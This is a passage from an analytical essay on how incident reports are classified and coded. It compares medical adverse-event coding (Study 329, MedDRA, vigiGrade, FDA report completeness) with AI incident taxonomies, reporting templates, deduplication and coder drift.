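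Cause and harm need separate fields because people often know one without the other. Actual and possible harm need separating too. In CSET's older edition, "severe" covers incidents in which a few people were killed or gravely injured, or almost were. A fatal crash and a narrow escape can therefore get the same severity code, and only the separate near-miss field distinguishes them. Coders marked that field "unclear" more often than they gave any other answer.

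The remaining choice is how detailed the categories should be, and here medicine has made costly mistakes in both directions.

### One trial under two dictionaries

In the 1990s, the drug company SmithKline Beecham ran Study 329, which tested the antidepressants paroxetine and imipramine against placebo in 275 adolescents with major depression. The protocol did not specify a dictionary for coding adverse events, and the company used its own, ADECS. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, recoded the clinicians' original wording with the MedDRA dictionary, without knowing which treatment each patient had received.

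The company's dictionary placed most suicidal thoughts and acts under "emotional lability", a term that suggests mood swings. The 2001 journal article reported suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in 5 patients on paroxetine and 1 on placebo. The company's internal report had 7 and 1, and the reanalysis found 11 and 2. The dictionary does not explain all of this difference, because the reanalysis also included events while patients were coming off the drug, and Le Noury and colleagues accept that other decisions about a few borderline cases would change the figures. But the label itself was harmful, because a doctor who read it in a table would not have learned that patients had tried to hurt themselves.

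Grouping hid a second difference, because the 2001 article had no psychiatric category and put psychiatric events under "nervous system" with headaches and dizziness. The published counts show the effect, and the last column compares events per patient.

| | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) | Paroxetine rate ÷ placebo rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "nervous system" events | 115 | 65 | 1.7 |
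| Headache and dizziness | 54 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Everything else in the group | 61 | 15 | 3.8 |

Headache and dizziness were about equally common in both groups of patients, so including them made the drug look much closer to placebo. This can happen even when every event is coded correctly.

The reanalysis is not a neutral standard either. MedDRA allows dizziness to be coded under the heart and circulation or under the nervous system, and the reanalysts put all of it under the heart and circulation because they thought the high doses of imipramine had probably caused most of it. This helped raise the number of cardiovascular events on imipramine from 60 in the company's report to 130 in the reanalysis. The reanalysts also acknowledge that others might see their team as biased, since doubts about the published conclusions had brought some of its members together. One researcher coded the events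 and another checked the codes, but the team did not calculate a measure of agreement.

Other trials had the same labelling problem as Study 329. In GSK's *Appendix VII*, a collection of case summaries from paroxetine trials in conditions other than depression, the preferred term for one clinician's "suicidal gesture" was again "emotional lability". The review by Schroll and colleagues also found studies in which the choice of dictionary greatly affected the summary of a product's side effects. *Duty to Warn*, a review of the evidence on antidepressants and suicidal behaviour, describes an examination of trial reports on four drugs in which some suicide attempts were labelled "emotional lability" or "worsening depression".

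When GSK later looked for suicide-related events, it searched the clinicians' original words filed under "emotional lability" for fragments such as "attempt", "cut" and "drown". If the company had kept only the codes, neither this search nor the 2015 reanalysis could have shown what "emotional lability" meant in each case.

### When finer terms hide an effect

More specific terms would have exposed the suicidal events in Study 329, but very specific terms can also hide an effect. The 2001 article listed only adverse events that affected at least 5% of patients, which means at least 5 people in a group of 93. Suppose 9 patients in a group that size become suicidal while taking a drug, and the dictionary has separate terms for the 4 with suicidal ideation, the 3 with a suicide attempt and the 2 with intentional self-injury. No term reaches 5 patients, so none appears in the table, although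 almost 10% of the group was affected.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which develops guidance on drug safety, calls this problem dilution. A CIOMS (2018) proposal aimed to stop MedDRA's fine detail from diluting true medical effects in product labels. MedDRA version 24.1 had more than 25,000 preferred terms, some for very similar concepts, according to slides from CIOMS (2025). Schroll and colleagues reached a similar view of clinical trials, where MedDRA's subdivisions seem to have made adverse events harder to detect statistically.

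Analysts can regroup related MedDRA terms either by counting by high-level term or by using Standardised MedDRA Queries, each a ready-made set of terms relevant to one medical question. Neither method was designed for product labels, so CIOMS's *Introduction to MedDRA Labeling Grouping (MLG)* (2024) sets out a standard way of grouping side effects for them.

Coding at a fine level and counting at a coarser one is therefore safer than coding coarsely, because an analyst can merge two terms later but can't split "emotional lability" without rereading the reports. But coders agree less on fine categories, as the London study of patients' complaints found. An analyst who chooses the groups after seeing the results can also make an effect appear or vanish, as the headaches in Study 329 show, so analysts have to fix the groups in advance.

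### MedDRA's codebook

Coders need a dictionary of terms and rules for choosing among them. The rules for MedDRA are in a guide called *MedDRA Term Selection: Points to Consider*, which an international working group updates with each release. MedDRA also includes concept descriptions for some terms. According to the National Library of Medicine, these describe how a concept is used in MedDRA and are not medical definitions.

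The guide mostly works through examples of reported wording, which show how to apply its rule of coding everything reported and adding nothing.

| What the report says | What the coder selects |
|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, with raised amylase and lipase | The three findings, but not pancreatitis, which a doctor might infer from them |
| Possible heart attack, with chest pain | Preferably both, because the diagnosis may change while the symptom will not |
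| Death from a heart attack | The heart attack, with death recorded separately as the outcome |
| "Turned green", with no other detail | "Unevaluable event", because it could describe the patient or the pills |

The guide tells coders to ask the reporter when the wording is ambiguous, and gives them a fallback if the reporter doesn't answer. *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021), a set of training slides, gives the example "glucose of 40", which is dangerously low in the units used in the United States and extremely high in those used in much of Europe. Without clarification, the coder selects "glucose abnormal", which loses whether the level was high or low but avoids guessing.

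Where several choices are defensible, the guide names a preferred option but lets organisations pick another if they document it and apply it consistently. Two companies can therefore follow the guide and still code the same report differently. Coders can also interpret the same rule differently, as the Norwegian coders did when they disagreed about whether an uncertain head injury counted as reported information.

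#### The rule on self-harm

The guide's rules on coding suicide attempts are especially strict. If a patient reportedly cut her own wrists, the coder selects "self inflicted laceration" and adds "suicide attempt" only if the report describes one. Coders must not assume that an overdose was a suicide attempt, even if it was reported as intentional.

Two coders can apply this rule the same way without guessing at anyone's motives. However, the count omits any attempt where nobody wrote down the intent, and people often have reasons not to. *Opening the black box of registration practice for self-harm and suicide attempts*, an interview study in emergency departments, found that staff who suspected self-harm were still more likely to code an accident if the patient described it as one. One secretary would find it very difficult to record a suicide attempt without being "absolutely 100% sure".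 A MedDRA coder who later works from such a record cannot recover the missing case.

A codebook can allow inference and still be reliable. After regulators raised concerns in 2003 about antidepressants and suicidal behaviour in young people, the FDA decided that the drug companies' labels for adverse events were too inconsistent to analyse. One company had counted a patient slapping herself in the face as a suicide attempt. Columbia University researchers then wrote a classification that let raters infer intent from specified evidence, such as the method, the number of pills taken or a history of attempts. It had separate categories for events without enough information.

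Nine experts applied the category system to 427 events from 25 trials. Three experts coded each event, and all three agreed on 366 (86%). Four FDA reviewers who weren't suicide specialists then recoded a sample that deliberately included extra difficult cases. They matched the experts 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.84.

Vague labels had inflated the count of suicide attempts and hidden other possibly suicidal events. The companies had classed events in 78 patients as suicide attempts, but the experts accepted only 33 of these and found one that the companies had missed. The experts also identified 26 possibly suicidal events that the companies had labelled as something else, such as an accidental injury.

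The raters had favourable conditions, since they were trained, the narratives were specially written, and three people read every case. Few teams that code AI incidents could do this for a whole database. Still, the result suggests that a reliable codebook can allow inference and spell out which evidence is enough.

### Taxonomies for AI incidents

The AI Incident Database hosts taxonomies from three sources, and AIAAIC has developed its own.

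CSET's harm taxonomy has the most detailed rules. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, two annotators classify each incident independently. A peer then reviews the annotations, and some go through a random quality check before publication. Most of the important questions take "yes", "no" or "maybe". The taxonomy separates tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm, such as discrimination or a violation of rights. Annotators first decide whether tangible harm occurred, without considering whether AI was involved. They answer a separate question about the link between the technology and the harm, then combine the answers into an overall level of AI harm.

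This design suits reliability studies well because it has independent coders and separate questions, but the database's description of the taxonomy gives no agreement figures. The peer review helps correct mistakes, but any measure of agreement has to use the labels from before it, when the annotators hadn't yet seen each other's answers.

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy focuses on technical causes. Coders record what the system was for, which methods it used and what went wrong technically, and mark each label as "known" or "potential". In the earlier example of 50 chatbot stories mentioning a software update, an analyst could publish 10 known update failures and 40 potential ones instead of a single total that depends on the coder. Coders could still disagree about when a suspicion is strong enough to count as "potential". A list of methods also goes out of date quickly.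 Sidhu and colleagues point out that coders using a list written before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now have to put most incidents under "other".

The MIT taxonomies were designed to classify risks described in research papers and were later adapted to incidents. The causal taxonomy has three fields, which record whether the main cause was a human, an AI or something else, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation, which the database's version divides into 23 subdomains.

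This origin makes the timing field nearly useless for incidents. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists software-assigned labels for 988 incidents, and 958 of them (97%) are "post-deployment". At that rate, two coders would agree on 94% of incidents by chance alone, so high raw agreement on timing would mean little.

The intent field shows how hard it is to compare taxonomies. In the MIT labels, 42% of incidents are intentional and 1% are "Other". In a similar field in CSET's older edition, 4% are "deliberate or expected" and 24% are "unclear". Some of the gap must come from the incidents themselves, because the MIT set includes many frauds and the CSET set covers only 100 incidents. The rest could come from the definitions or from the difference between human and automatic coding, but we can't separate these explanations using the totals alone.

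AIAAIC's harm taxonomy sorts harms by what they affect, with types such as physical, psychological, financial and reputational harm. Its designers revised it after crowdsourced annotators tried to apply it, which is a good way to find unclear definitions before anyone relies on the counts. Human agreement figures are hard to find for the other taxonomies, and Sidhu and colleagues cite none in their review of CSET, GMF and MIT.

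### Coding the triage story twice

Careful readers would disagree about how to apply the definitions to the invented triage story, in which a man has a heart attack after a chatbot advises a routine appointment.

| Question | One careful reader | Another careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| CSET: was an AI system involved? | Yes, it was a chatbot | Maybe, since it could be following fixed rules |
| CSET: did tangible harm occur? | Yes | Yes |
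| CSET: is the technology clearly linked to the harm? | Yes, better advice might have got him treated in time | Maybe, since he might have had the heart attack anyway |
| CSET: how autonomous was the system? | Level 1, as no member of staff was overseeing it | Level 3, as it gave advice and the patient decided |
| MIT: who or what was the main cause? | AI, because the advice was wrong | Human, because the hospital relied on an unsuitable tool |
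| MIT: was the outcome intended? | No | No |
| MIT: when did it arise? | After deployment | After deployment |
| MIT: which subdomain? | Lack of capability or robustness | Overreliance and unsafe use |

A better codebook could resolve some of these differences. CSET's level 3 describes a system that informs a human who then chooses what to do, but the definition does not specify whether that human can be the patient. One added sentence would settle this. The MIT subdomains need a rule for which one takes priority when several fit. The definition of overreliance mentions medical emergencies, so the second reader has good grounds for choosing it, but a third reader could reasonably choose "false or misleading information", which covers false beliefs that lead to physical harm. A rule such as "if the system's output was wrong, code the system's failure even if the user trusted it" would lead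 all three readers to the same code, but overreliance would then appear less often in the data.

No rule can settle whether the tool was AI or whether earlier treatment would have prevented the heart attack, because the story doesn't contain those facts. At best, a codebook can require both readers to answer "maybe".

The choice of subdomain could change the totals a lot. The database lists 253 incidents under lack of capability or robustness. If each incident has one domain, as the counts suggest, at most 40 of the 988 fall under human-computer interaction, the domain that includes overreliance. If coders moved 20 cases like the triage story from lack of capability to overreliance, the first category would shrink by 8% and the human-computer interaction domain would grow by at least half. A reader could easily mistake that coding change for a real increase in overreliance.

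### One taxonomy or several?

The main argument for a common taxonomy is that it lets people combine data. *Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials* describes an effort to pool the side effects recorded in many statin trials, which had used numerous coding formats. The researchers converted all the data to a common dictionary based on MedDRA so that they could examine any type of event across all the trials. Before this conversion, two trials could have appeared to differ only because they used different dictionaries.

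The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because it assumes that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. An engineer may want to know which technical fault to fix and a regulator who was hurt, so a single list of categories would serve at least one of them badly. A single taxonomy would also spread its mistakes to everyone who used it. If every drug company had used the dictionary from Study 329, which coded suicidal events as "emotional lability", those events would have been hidden across the whole industry.

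The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets conditions for new taxonomies. Definitions should be clear enough to resolve disputes, the number of categories should be manageable, and ideally other people should be able to map the taxonomy to the main existing ones. Categories should also describe incidents without blaming anyone. That is difficult for a field like MIT's, which records the main cause as a human, an AI or "Other", and where 980 of the 988 incidents are labeled as human or AI. The policy does not include a test of whether two coders agree. This is a serious omission, because two coders can interpret a definition differently even when it seems clear to its author.

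Maps between taxonomies offer a compromise. Medicine uses SNOMED CT for patients' records and MedDRA for regulation, and SNOMED International's *MedDRA ICH Criteria for Change Request* sets out how the two organisations agree on changes to the maps between them. But a map works only where the categories correspond. CSET's answers about injury and autonomy don't contain enough information to classify the triage story as overreliance or lack of robustness, so someone would have to reread the story.

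The database's case for several taxonomies is convincing for causes, where the questions differ. It is weaker for basic facts that almost every user needs, such as whether harm occurred, what kind, and whether the source states or only suggests that AI caused it. Asking the same few questions about these facts for every incident would make the totals comparable and still let specialists add their own categories. Even a simple comparison between taxonomies is currently difficult because the older CSET labels cover 100 incidents and the MIT labels 988, so at most 100 incidents can have both.

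## What a narrative must contain to be coded

No codebook can supply a fact that nobody wrote down. For coding purposes, the quality of a narrative is the presence, clarity and consistency of the facts that a code depends on. Length and style matter much less. A 2,000-word feature on the invented triage case could cover the man's marriage, his recovery and the hospital's finances and still give a coder no way to tell why the chatbot's advice was bad. This invented log entry would be far more useful:

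> Triage tool v3.2. Pt typed "chest pain since noon, sweating". Reply: book routine appt. No nurse review. Tues: MI, raised troponin.

The narrative includes the version, the input, the output, the lack of human review and a blood test that points to heart damage, but not what the update changed. It is therefore good for coding harm or missing oversight but poor for coding a faulty software change.

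Without the blood test, a coder couldn't be sure what "MI" meant. Sharma's training slides list it as an ambiguous abbreviation because it can mean myocardial infarction (a heart attack) or mitral incompetence (a leaking heart valve). Suppose 100 reports contain only "MI", and 80 of the writers meant a heart attack. Two coders who guess independently, each choosing heart attack 80% of the time, will agree on about 68 reports, and each will be right about 68 times. More training won't help, because only the writers know what they meant. If both coders followed a rule that "MI" always means heart attack, they would agree on all 100 reports but miscode the same 20.

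### The vigiGrade completeness score

*vigiGrade* (Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist, 2013) introduced a way to score the completeness of reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of suspected side effects. A report starts with a score of 1 and loses a percentage for each missing fact. Three experts with medical training agreed on each penalty based on how much the fact matters for judging whether the drug caused the reaction.

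| Missing fact | Penalty | Multiply the score by |
|---|---|---|
| Time from start of treatment to reaction | 50% | 0.5 |
| Reason for treatment; outcome; sex; age | 30% each | 0.7 each |
| Dose; country; reporter's occupation; type of report; free-text comments | 10% each | 0.9 each |

Vague facts lose less than missing ones. An age group instead of an exact age costs 10%, for example.

Suppose a woman reports that her 58-year-old husband had a heart attack after he started a new tablet, and that he has recovered. She adds a short comment but doesn't give the dates, the reason for the prescription or the dose. The score is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.315. If she provides the dates of the first tablet and the heart attack in a follow-up call, the score doubles to 0.63. If she also remembers what the tablet was for, it reaches 0.90, above the 0.8 that Bergvall and colleagues require for a "well-documented"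 report. When a report names several suspected drugs or reactions, the final score is the average across all drug-reaction pairs.

Of the 3.3 million reports that entered VigiBase between January 2007 and January 2012, only 13% were well documented. The median completeness score was 0.41, about what a report would get if it lacked the time to onset, the dose and any comments. A 2026 analysis, *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, gives a mean of 0.35 for reports before 2015 and 0.38 for later ones. These figures don't continue the earlier series. Bergvall and colleagues found an average of 0.45 for all reports up to January 2012, so the method or the data have probably changed.

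The score counts only facts that a computer can find in the proper field, which is a serious limitation for judging narratives. If the woman had written "three days after the first tablet" in her comment and left the date fields blank, the report would still score 0.315, although any coder could read the answer. An incorrect date would get full marks if it was in the proper field. In 2011, the average score of US reports fell from 0.45 to 0.30, even though reporters had done nothing different, because the files recorded the unit of age in a nonstandard format. The database's staff discovered the fault through the score and told the FDA, and later versions of VigiBase dealt with it.

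Data exports can also remove facts from a narrative. *Vigi4Eudra-score*, which adapts the score to the European Union's database, mentions that exported tables include only the first 3,000 characters of each narrative. A coder using such a table could miss a diagnosis that appears after that point.

### Gaps in reports to the FDA

Studies of reports to the FDA usually count missing fields without weighting them. In *Completeness of Serious Adverse Drug Event Reports*, Moore, Furberg and colleagues (2016) called a report reasonably complete if it gave the patient's age and sex and the date of the event. According to Pharmafile, a trade news site, they examined 847,039 reports. Of the serious reports that patients and health workers sent directly to the FDA, 85% met this modest standard, compared with 49.4% of those from drug manufacturers. Manufacturers supplied over 96% of all cases.

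Some of this gap may exist because manufacturers often hear about an event second-hand. But Drug Topics reports that at the four worst companies, at most 15% of reports were reasonably complete. Patients' memories are unlikely to vary that much between companies, so the companies' own procedures probably matter a great deal.

Two other sources show similar gaps. The FDA (2015) published counts of missing fields in one quarter's reports. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* (Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues, 2025) covers reports on three classes of diabetes drugs.

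| Reports to the FDA | Number | No age | No event date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues, 2013–2014 | 847,039 | 36% | 44% |
| FDA, first quarter of 2015 | 317,173 | 39% | 42% |
| Dedefo and colleagues, diabetes drugs, 2014–2023 | 269,763 | 49% | 50% |

The rows show that a reader often can't establish when the event happened. They don't show a trend, because they cover different drugs and kinds of report. Some fields are more complete in other countries' reports. For example, *A manufacturer-aware cross-system benchmark for pediatric pharmacovigilance signal concordance* found no exact age in 42.0% of FDA reports and 23.0% of Canadian ones.

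Coders can assign a code only when the report contains every fact that code requires, so average completeness can overstate how many reports they can code. In the FDA reports that Dedefo and colleagues studied, the average report had 78% of the seven fields they checked, but only 30% of reports had all seven.

Some kinds of reports also omit facts more often than others. Age was present in 68% of the serious FDA reports on diabetes drugs and 38% of the non-serious ones, so an analyst who dropped every report without an age would make side effects look more serious than they are. AI incident reports probably have a similar bias, since lawsuits and official investigations tend to follow severe harm and also produce the best documents.

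### When the report misleads every coder

A report can be complete and still contradict itself. Crépin, Villeneuve and Merle presented a poster in 2014, *Quality of serious adverse events reporting to academic sponsors of clinical trials*, which Sharma's slides summarise. The most frequent error, at 15%, was a description of the event that didn't match the rest of the report. The outcome was missing in 12.1%, the name of the trial product in 11.2%, an assessment of cause in 9.3% and the seriousness of the event in 3.6%. A completeness score would catch most of these gaps but not the contradictions. If the event line is "rash" but the text below it describes a life-threatening skin reaction, two coders can disagree because they relied on different lines.

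Coders can't detect an error that runs through the whole report. When health workers in Sweden report an incident with health software, the manufacturer must investigate it, which creates a second account of the same event. *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden* (Jabin, Steen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two accounts for 37 incidents. Two researchers independently coded both accounts. Their kappas ranged from 0.82 to 0.89, which is usually labelled "almost perfect" agreement, but many of the codes changed between the health worker's account and the manufacturer's.

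| What the researchers coded | Incidents with enough text in both accounts | Code changed |
|---|---|---|
| Type of issue | 33 | 22 |
| Human or technical cause | 32 | 15 |
| Consequence | 31 | 4 |

(The paper describes the 15 changes of cause as "over two-thirds" of the incidents, but its own table shows that they are fewer than half.)

In one case, a patient's summary contained information about someone else. The coders first attributed this to human error, but investigators traced it to a fault in how the software threaded messages. Based on the health workers' descriptions, the coders had blamed human factors in eight incidents. After the investigations, six of these had a purely technical cause, one had both kinds of cause, and one had no usable account from the manufacturer. Changes in the opposite direction almost cancelled these out, so the totals only went from 28 technical and 8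 human causes to 24 and 10. An analyst who compared only the totals would have thought the original reports were fairly accurate.

A changed code does not always mean the first one was wrong. The label "no output" fell from 11 incidents to 1, while "system configuration" rose from 4 to 11. One event can involve both a blank screen and a wrong setting, but health workers can see only the screen. Much of the change in type therefore occurs because the taxonomy mixes symptoms with causes. The switches between human and technical causes are stronger evidence that the first code was wrong. Manufacturers have an interest in blaming users, which might explain some of the eight switches from technical to human, but not the seven in which a technical cause replaced or joined a human one.

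The sample is small and includes only fully investigated incidents, but the difference between harm and cause is large enough to take seriously. Front-line staff could usually see what had happened to the patient, but often misjudged or couldn't see what had happened inside the software. Journalists have even less access to the software.

### Stated facts or inference from context

According to Sharma's slides, drug companies must follow a strict version of MedDRA's rule against adding information. They must not interpret the reported wording or draw on other sources.

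Requiring the code to follow the reported words makes sense because the coder has never met the patient, and the company benefits if its drug appears to cause milder problems. The slides warn against "soft coding", which means choosing a less specific and less severe term, such as coding liver failure as raised liver enzymes. Under the strict rule, an auditor can detect soft coding by comparing the code with the report. The rule also leaves the inference to whoever saw the patient. The slides advise reporters to write "myocardial infarction", where possible, instead of listing chest pain, breathlessness, sweating and an abnormal heart trace.

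The case for inference is that words are often unclear without context. "Decreased BS" can refer to breath sounds, bowel sounds or blood sugar. In a report about an insulin overdose, almost any reader would choose blood sugar, and a coder who refused to would discard an obvious fact. In one of Sharma's examples, software that ignored context coded "allergic to CAT scan" as an allergy to cats. A strict rule against inference also misses cases, such as the possibly suicidal events that the Columbia University experts found by inferring intent.

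The choice between a strict rule and inference depends on which errors are worse for the purpose. A strict rule undercounts, but similarly for every coder. Inference recovers real cases but also lets coders' own theories influence the codes, as happened when some of the Norwegian coders took the suspected medicine into account.

Recording stated and inferred codes separately avoids much of this dilemma. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy labels technical causes as "known" or "potential", and its annotators also save the relevant snippet of text and their reasons for the label. Paeth and colleagues point out that experts can then review a label and upgrade or downgrade it. Recording all this takes longer than ticking a box, but an analyst can later apply either rule without rereading every narrative.

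Press accounts are a further difficulty because the strict rule works only if whoever states a fact was in a position to know it. A doctor who reports a heart attack has usually seen a test result, but a journalist who blames a software update may be repeating a guess. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) describes how articles about Amazon's hiring algorithm, which discriminated against women, framed the same evidence differently. Some blamed sexist input data, while others wrongly presented such algorithms as better than human judgement. A codebook for AI incidents therefore needs a field for who asserted the cause, such as the developer, a court, the injured person or the journalist.

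### Facts that press accounts leave out

Five facts that press accounts usually omit affect a large share of the codes in current AI taxonomies.

| Missing fact | Codes that the gap blocks | Who might know |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Faulty software change; whether two incidents share a fault | The developer |
| Settings, including added instructions, tools and filters | Level of autonomy; whether the developer or the organisation using the system introduced the fault | The organisation using the system |
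| What the user typed or uploaded | Malfunction or misuse | The user, or the system's logs |
| What the person did next | Overreliance; whether the output contributed to the harm | The person, or witnesses |
| Who verified the harm | Whether harm occurred, and how severe it was | A doctor, court or insurer |

In the triage story, what the man typed could change the code. If he typed "crushing chest pain", the chatbot malfunctioned, but if he typed "a bit of indigestion", a routine appointment may have been reasonable advice. His actions matter just as much, because the bad advice may have made no difference if he had already decided not to go to hospital and used the chatbot only to book an appointment.

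In vigiGrade, a missing time from treatment to reaction carries the largest penalty, because a drug can't have caused a reaction that came before it. The equivalent in the triage story is the time from the update to the bad advice, which is missing.

Even the developer may be unable to fill every gap in a narrative. Paeth and colleagues note that a language model's behaviour depends partly on the text users supply and on changes made by the organisations that deploy it. Logs may not record enough detail, and someone may destroy or corrupt them. Coders will therefore be unable to assign a cause to some incidents, even after reporting becomes mandatory.

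AI incident databases could measure these gaps, as medicine does. Recording whether the narrative states, only implies or lacks the evidence for each code would be more useful than a single completeness score, which would be misleading. The triage story, for example, contains enough to code the harm but far too little to code the cause, and an average would hide that difference. The "unclear" answers in CSET's older labels already provide a rough version of this per-code record.

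### Duplicates, syndicated stories and updates

A database may hold several reports of one event, because a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer can each file one. To find duplicates in the FDA data, Dedefo and colleagues looked for reports with the same case number, or with different case numbers but identical entries in nine fields: suspected drug, reactions, sex, event date, age, type of reporter, date received, reason for treatment and country.

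Missing facts weaken this method. If one report gives the patient's age and the other doesn't, the two won't match. Reports about two patients are also easier to confuse if both leave out the age and date. The method also requires the same type of reporter, so a patient's report will never match a doctor's report of the same event unless they share a case number.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase, uses a more flexible method called vigiMatch. It gives each pair of reports a match score and flags pairs that score above a threshold as suspected duplicates. The centre set the threshold by comparing the scores of confirmed duplicates with those of random pairs.

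AI incident databases contain many more repeated accounts. When Ledford downloaded the AI Incident Database in August 2024, it held 3,545 news reports on 721 incidents, or about 5 per incident. In the OECD's monitor, 600 US incidents that affected workers had 6,744 reports, or about 11 each. Counting articles instead of incidents largely measures press attention. Ledford's example is the Hollywood strikes, which received heavy coverage regardless of how much AI harmed workers in that industry.

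Twenty newspapers that print the same agency story amount to one source, because the copies add no evidence. The OECD's monitor labels an event by the majority of its articles, so unless it removes the copies first, a widely syndicated mistake can override a correct local report. Ledford also found that the monitor took each incident's headline and summary from the news source with the most web traffic, but high traffic doesn't guarantee accuracy.

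Independent articles about the same event add evidence, but two coders who read different articles may disagree even if both apply the codebook perfectly. The codebook therefore has to specify which articles coders read. Corrections and investigations can overturn the first account, as the Swedish incidents show, so the safest practice is to keep each dated version, code the latest one, and record which version each code came from.

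Another person harmed by the same fault is a new case, not a duplicate. The AI Incident Database calls such cases "variants", which share the causes and AI system of a known incident and produce similar harms. Identifying a variant requires the technical details that press accounts tend to lack. Paeth and colleagues report that accounts and investigations of car accidents group crashes together with no way to tell them apart. They cite a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Some records cover thousands of people, which also complicates counting.

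### Reporting templates

Asking for a fact when someone files a report is easier than reconstructing it later. Sidhu and colleagues compared three templates for AI incident reports, from the European Commission, the OECD and CSET.

| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | EU database ID, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | Context of use, autonomy, whether several systems interacted | Technical documents such as model cards and datasheets |
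| The cause | Open questions at first, with root causes left to the final report | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error | Detailed categories from the start |
| The harm | Focuses on users | Covers many groups, such as children, trade unions and businesses | Also covers how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it |

For coding, the Commission's version numbers and the OECD's questions about context would be more useful together than either is alone. A reporter who has to choose one of the OECD's or CSET's detailed cause categories on the first day may guess, and later coders may treat the guess as a finding.

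Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template, which deals with this risk better. Reporters describe what the system observably did, without causal explanations, and enter suspected causes in a separate section that has "unknown" as an option. They mark dates and numbers of victims as known, estimated or unknown. An ID links the initial, follow-up and final reports, which would also prevent many duplicates.

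The template requires the model's name and version and has optional fields for settings and actual use. It has no specific field for what the user typed, what the person did next or who verified the harm, but adding a question for each would fix that.

The evidence that templates improve reports comes from medicine and is mixed. A longer form doesn't guarantee better answers. Bergvall and colleagues compared reports in an older international format with reports in E2B, its much more extensive replacement. They found that 11% of the E2B reports were well documented, compared with 22% of the older ones. E2B reports more often gave the reason for treatment (52% against 39%) but less often gave the patient's age (60% against 92%) or the outcome (47% against 75%).

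Easier forms may lead to better-documented reports. Of the E2B reports entered through VigiFlow, the WHO programme's online tool, 29% were well documented. Denmark's online form for patients is easy to use and concentrates on the key facts. More than 60% of Danish reports from patients and other non-professionals were well documented, compared with 4% worldwide.

None of these comparisons is an experiment, and the countries differ in many other ways. Italy's system was largely paper-based, yet it had the highest share of well-documented reports, at 65%. Bergvall and colleagues say that the countries with the highest shares all work hard to get the information and contact the doctor or patient when the first report isn't enough. These efforts may matter more than the form.

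Giving reporters practical help can also raise the number of reports. *Quality of Active versus Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* describes a Dutch children's hospital where a support team began filling in the forms. The hospital sent 51 reports in a year, compared with 7 to 9 in each of the previous three years.

Sidhu and colleagues did not test their template on real reporters. A useful test would randomly assign reporters to different forms, have two coders code every report, and compare the codes with the findings of later investigations. Measuring only whether reporters filled in the fields would miss errors like those in the Swedish reports.

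Short deadlines could make reports less complete, whatever template is used. The share of well-documented reports in VigiBase was around 25% until 1980 and later fell to 13%, and Bergvall and colleagues ask whether rules that require reports within 15 days contributed. They can't separate the effect of these rules from that of other changes, such as mandatory reporting by industry. The deadlines in Article 73 of the EU AI Act are also too short for many technical investigations, so coders who want to know the cause will often have to wait for the final report.

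## When the same account gets a different code later

If a database adopts a better reporting form in January, its coders may find more software failures in February simply because reporters now mention updates. At least four things besides a real change in events can make a category grow or shrink over time:

- **A coder's habits shift.** A coder who marked the cause of the triage story as "unknown" reads several investigations that blame updates. A year later she codes a similar story as "faulty software change".
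- **The team changes.** She leaves, and a more lenient colleague takes over.
- **The taxonomy or codebook changes.** A new edition tells coders to accept a suspicious date as enough evidence of a faulty update.
- **Reporters describe events differently.** Journalists start asking vendors about recent updates and printing the answers.

Only the first is strictly coder drift, in which the same coder, using the same rules, starts to code the same kind of narrative differently. On a chart of annual totals, all four look like a rise in faulty updates. A team that has kept its old narratives can distinguish the four, at least partly, by recoding some of those narratives.

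| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Coder's habits | The same coder recodes old narratives under the old rules, without seeing her first codes | She now uses the category more often |
| Team | Old and new coders code the same narratives under the same rules | The new coders use the category more often |
| Codebook | The same coder applies both editions to the same narratives | The new edition gives a higher total |
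| Reporters | The current coder recodes old narratives | The old codes hold up, so the difference lies in the newer texts |

The last result would look the same if faulty updates really had become more common. Distinguishing a real increase from an apparent one requires evidence from outside the narratives, such as vendors' records or the date when a reporting form changed.

### A 57% rise in which nothing happened

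A hypothetical hospital receives 1,000 incident reports a year, and 100 of them are truly serious in each of two years. The coder's sensitivity is the share of serious reports she marks as serious, and her specificity is the share of the other reports she leaves unmarked. Between the two years, she becomes more willing to call a report serious.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.90 |
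| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Serious reports marked as serious | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Other reports marked as serious | 45 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Published share of serious reports | 11.5% | 18% |
| Kappa between the coder and the truth | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The published share rises by 57%, mostly because of the small drop in specificity. That drop adds 45 false alarms because there are nine times as many non-serious reports as serious ones, while the much larger gain in sensitivity adds only 20 correct codes.

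Kappa hardly changes, so a team that checked its coder against reference labels once a year and looked only at kappa would conclude that her coding was stable. To detect the change, the team would have to look at the two kinds of error separately. With both error rates for each year, an analyst can also calculate the true 10%.

Drift can also hide a real change. With the second year's coding habits, the hospital would publish 11.5% again only if the true share had fallen to 1.9%. Its managers would see no change even though serious incidents had fallen by four fifths.

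### The same people a year or more later

In repeat-coding studies, people code the same material twice. These studies mostly report how many codes changed, but identifying drift requires knowing whether the changes tend to go in one direction.

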